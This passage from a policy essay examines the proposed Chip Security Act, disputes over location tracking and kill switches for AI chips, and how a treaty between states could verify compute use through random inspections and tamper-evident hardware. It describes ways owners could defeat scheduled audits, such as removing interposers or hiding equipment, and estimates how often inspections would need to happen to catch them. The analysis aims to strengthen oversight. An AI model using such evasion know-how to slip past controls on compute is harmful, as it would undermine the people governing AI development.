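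Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the committee's text refers to "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. This is a serious weakness because an owner who knows the date can remove an interposer, borrow missing chips or move incriminating equipment elsewhere. Surprise is less important if tampering leaves permanent evidence, such as a hole in a casing, but the owner could still hide the damaged machine. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations by requiring both the audit dates and the serial numbers to be chosen at random.

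Supporters and opponents also disagree about kill switches. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a page defending the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids them. But the passage it quotes says only that the law "may not be construed as requiring" mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality. That would stop the Commerce Department from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but it does not prohibit a manufacturer from building one.

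### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November, Bot Mutiny reports. He said that when technical safeguards came up in private, NVIDIA's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put anything in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

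Foster has an interest in the bill and his account is second-hand, but it is consistent with what NVIDIA has acknowledged elsewhere. Transformer notes that the company says its GPUs can already gather the necessary telemetry, and by requiring Fleet Intelligence outside the US, NVIDIA assumes that software can help verify where chips are.

"Infeasible" therefore looks too strong for a basic location check. "Untested" is fairer if it means that nobody has run such a system on a large scale against owners trying to defeat it. Foster's account doesn't settle whether the system would withstand them, because a company can truthfully say it can add a location signal without promising that a smuggler can't forge one.

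CSET proposes a sensible test, in which regulators would first let each responsible company choose its own method of location verification, then compare the results and decide whether to mandate one. The test should include teams who try to cheat, because with only cooperative customers it would mainly measure reliability.

### A treaty between rivals

States that have signed a treaty would be the hardest chip owners to deter from tampering. A state can afford to practice on thousands of chips, and it may expect a military advantage worth far more than any fine. No court can compel it to pay, so the penalty depends on what the other parties are willing to do. They might resume their own restricted work or cut off chip supplies, but the cheating state may doubt that they will.

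Inspectors also have to find a violation before the violator benefits from it. Suppose a forbidden training run takes 100 days and inspectors visit at random times, twice a year on average. The chance of at least one inspection during the run is only 42%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 11 inspections a year. If each inspection had a 78% chance of detecting the tampering, a 95% chance of detection would take about 14. Continuous monitoring would shorten the delay before detection, so a treaty needs devices that report between inspections as well as seals that inspectors can check for past tampering.

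Evidence of tampering still has a political advantage over hardware that disables itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of member states and cannot shut down their reactors remotely. Ansari expects many states to reject AI chips that a foreign government could shut down remotely, and notes that the idea of fully automatic enforcement on the chip has met the same objection. O'Gara and colleagues treat requiring chips to have a licence to operate as a possible future step, when the risks justify it or a government is dealing with less trusted actors.

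A treaty could therefore accept hardware that a state can eventually break into, but only if no single break exposes the whole fleet, inspections are frequent, and the other parties have agreed in advance how to respond. It would also have to cover chips at undeclared sites by other means, such as records from the factories that make them.

Time may be the tightest constraint. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread enough. States can impose such mechanisms most easily while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. He estimates that new factories and distributed training could weaken their ability to do so by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. Work that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, which is too late in the pessimistic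 case and leaves little time to spare in the optimistic one.
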